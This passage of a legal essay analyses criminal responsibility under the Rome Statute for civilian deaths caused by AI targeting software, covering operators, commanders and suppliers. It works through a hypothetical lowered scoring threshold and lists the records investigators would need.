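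Even under Article 30, a prosecutor could point to the number of attacks. If each target has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 targets include no civilians is about one in 38,000. The officer is therefore practically certain that some of the attacks will hit civilians, without knowing which. The objection is that the crime depends on whom the attacker means to hit in each attack. A court could also use the same reasoning to convict the commander of almost any long campaign, since every army knows it will make mistakes.

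That objection is persuasive when the error rate is low and the force has done what it can to reduce it. It is weaker when the officer knows more about the targets. In the earlier illustration based on Lavender, only 46 per cent of people with exactly eight features were members. An officer who knows that figure, has no other evidence and attacks people from that group can't credibly claim to believe that each one is probably a fighter. Skipping a quick check that would have caught many of the errors would also make the risk harder to justify. A prosecutor would therefore want the error rate for the victim's group and proof that the accused had seen it.

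### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Military commanders can be convicted on a lower standard. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes them responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would then have to make sure developers had trained and tested it properly, and intervene when it went wrong. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this responsibility to developers and procurement officers, who in their view each exercise a kind of command over part of the system.

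Holding commanders criminally responsible for careless supervision of software would give them a good reason to ask about error rates. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a crime by someone under the commander's control, and software can't commit one because it has no intent. If the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Punishing the commander anyway would in effect create a new offence, which is a matter for legislators more than judges.

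The test is stricter for civilian leaders, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, allege this kind of responsibility for attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests the case could let the Court examine war crimes involving AI, but lists many obstacles.

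### Suppliers as accomplices

The ICC can try people but not companies, so a case against a supplier would have to name its executives or engineers. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an analysis by Rosa Villar Orero from October 2026, takes up the question of whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The Statute offers two main routes:

- Assistance (Article 25(3)(c)). The accused helped someone commit a crime, which includes providing the means, and did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it.
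- Contribution to a group crime (Article 25(3)(d)). The accused intentionally contributed to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The accused must either have aimed to further the group's criminal activity or have known that the group intended to commit the crime.

The contribution is probably the easier part to prove. Article 25(3)(c) sets no minimum for it. Customary law, which other tribunals have applied, requires help to have a substantial effect on the crime. But according to a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, help can qualify even if the helper was far away, the perpetrator didn't know about it, or the crime could have happened without it. Software that nominated the victim would probably qualify. General-purpose cloud storage is a harder case, because the army may have used it for payroll as well as targeting.

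The mental state is harder to establish. Ventura (2020) credits the trial judgment in *Bemba et al.*, an ICC case about corruptly influenced witnesses, with clarifying what "purpose" means. The judges required the helper to aim to facilitate the offence; knowing that the help would do so was not enough. An executive who sells targeting software for profit, and would prefer that it killed no civilians, seems to lack that aim. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, are more confident that people who provide the means for crimes by autonomous weapons would be liable under this provision.

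A prosecutor could avoid the problem by using the group-crime provision, which can be satisfied by knowledge alone. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* describes a reading under which prosecutors would always be likely to choose this lower standard. However, the supplier must know that the group intends to commit a crime, and officers who honestly mistook civilians for fighters had no such intention.

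A supplier may learn a lot during a war. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from the supplier while they are in use. Militaries without enough technical knowledge may also depend on the supplier's advice. An engineer who keeps adjusting a model after seeing reports that it flags civilians is easier to prosecute than one who delivered finished software years earlier.

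Bruun and Bo distinguish a supplier's legal responsibilities from its exposure to attack. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served civilians. A data centre is a lawful target only if it meets both parts of the test in Article 52(2), whether or not anyone at the company has committed a crime. An executive who is an accomplice to a war crime can still be a civilian whom the enemy may not attack. An engineer who lowers a threshold during an operation might be directly participating in hostilities, and so temporarily lose that protection, without committing any crime.

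Companies also set their own limits on military use, but Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes these as commitments that the companies can revise. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn that states may rely too much on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

### An example: one lowered threshold

Suppose a supplier delivers software that scores people as members of an armed group, with a default threshold of 80. The supplier reports that, in tests, 95 per cent of people who scored at least 80 were members, but only 70 per cent of those who scored at least 60. When targets run short, a staff officer who has read the test report lowers the threshold to 60, and the list grows from 400 names to 1,000. The commander, who sees only the label "member" and remembers the figure of 95 per cent, approves the attacks, one of which kills a teacher who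 scored 64.

The original list contained about 20 civilians and the longer one contains about 300, so about 280 of the 600 names the officer added, or 47 per cent, are civilians.

The state is responsible for the actions of both the officer and the commander. If each added name took an hour to check, 15 analysts could have checked all 600 in a 40-hour week. If the attacks could have waited that long, the state probably breached its duty to verify.

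The staff officer could have worked out the 47 per cent from the report. On the wider view, knowingly taking that risk could be reckless. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would argue that she knew civilians would be attacked in the ordinary course of events. She might answer that she expected analysts to check each name, but messages showing she knew nobody was checking would undermine this defence. The commander's innocence would not necessarily protect her, because the Statute also covers crimes committed through another person who is not guilty.

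The commander made an honest mistake, and a court would probably acquit him of directing an attack at civilians. He could still be responsible as a superior if the officer committed a crime and the commander should have known about it. The list more than doubled overnight, which might have prompted him to ask why. If he learned about the new threshold and continued the attacks, he could no longer rely on the 95 per cent figure.

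The supplier chose a cautious default and disclosed what would happen at a lower one, so its staff bear little responsibility. If they had hidden the 70 per cent figure, they might face a claim for fraud or breach of contract, but concealment alone would not make them accomplices. Their position would be much worse if one of the supplier's engineers had lowered the threshold at the officer's request, knowing that nobody checked the names and that many of the people listed were civilians.

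### Is there a responsibility gap?

Cho (2026) argues in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* that decision-support software creates a potential "responsibility gap" through which commanders may escape liability. Cho proposes a rebuttable presumption of recklessness. A commander who authorised a high-risk system, or failed to prevent its use, would be liable unless he could show due diligence. In the example, the commander would have to explain what he did to find out the threshold.

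The presumption would encourage commanders to ask questions and keep records. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the ICC probably could not adopt it without an amendment. Scharf and Bazzy also see a dangerous gap, but reject proposals for strict liability, which would not require proof of a guilty mind. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), which is mainly about autonomous weapons, calls for rules that reach beyond individual intent.

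West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that command responsibility and state responsibility are enough. In her view, the main task is to give commanders the predictability, training and discipline they need before they can rely on a system for which they are legally liable. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the idea that accountability gaps are inevitable. She sees targeting errors as chains of human and machine errors, for which the whole socio-technical system needs to be accountable.

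The two sides are partly describing different problems. Sometimes nobody had a guilty mind, and then there is no war crime, just as there is none when a clerk working without software mistypes an address. Better records can't change that, though they can help establish the state's responsibility or support a charge of negligence under national military law. In other cases somebody knew enough to be guilty, but nobody can prove it. Here West's reply is convincing, provided the records exist and investigators can see them. A force could still protect its commanders by keeping error rates off their screens, so it also needs a rule that whoever approves a target must be told the current threshold and its measured precision.

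### The records an investigator needs

To connect each decision with a person and with what that person knew, an investigator would need:

- the legal definition in force, and the name of the official who adopted it;
- the instructions given to the analysts who labelled the training data;
- test reports with error rates at each threshold, and a list of who received them;
- every change of threshold, with the time, the reason and the names of those who requested and authorised it;
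- a frozen copy of the model and of the data it used for the strike;
- what the approving officer's screen displayed;
- warnings and rejected recommendations, and who read them;
- orders about how many targets to produce and how quickly;
- messages between the force and the supplier during the operation; and
- the evidence of who the victims were.

The frozen copy matters because, as Scharf and Bazzy warn, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked if it has changed since the attack. With the copy, investigators in the example could run the old model on the old data and see whether the teacher still scored 64.

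By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed a non-binding American declaration which, as West explains, calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The declaration doesn't give outsiders access. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to disclose AI's role in the use of force. Responsible Statecraft proposes mandatory disclosure of algorithms for reviews after a strike, and independent investigators with binding rights of access, on the model of international aviation rules.

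Aviation investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. Soldiers may write fewer notes if they expect a prosecutor to read them. A force could hold a safety inquiry separately from any criminal one, and rely on automatic logs that the unit under investigation can't edit.
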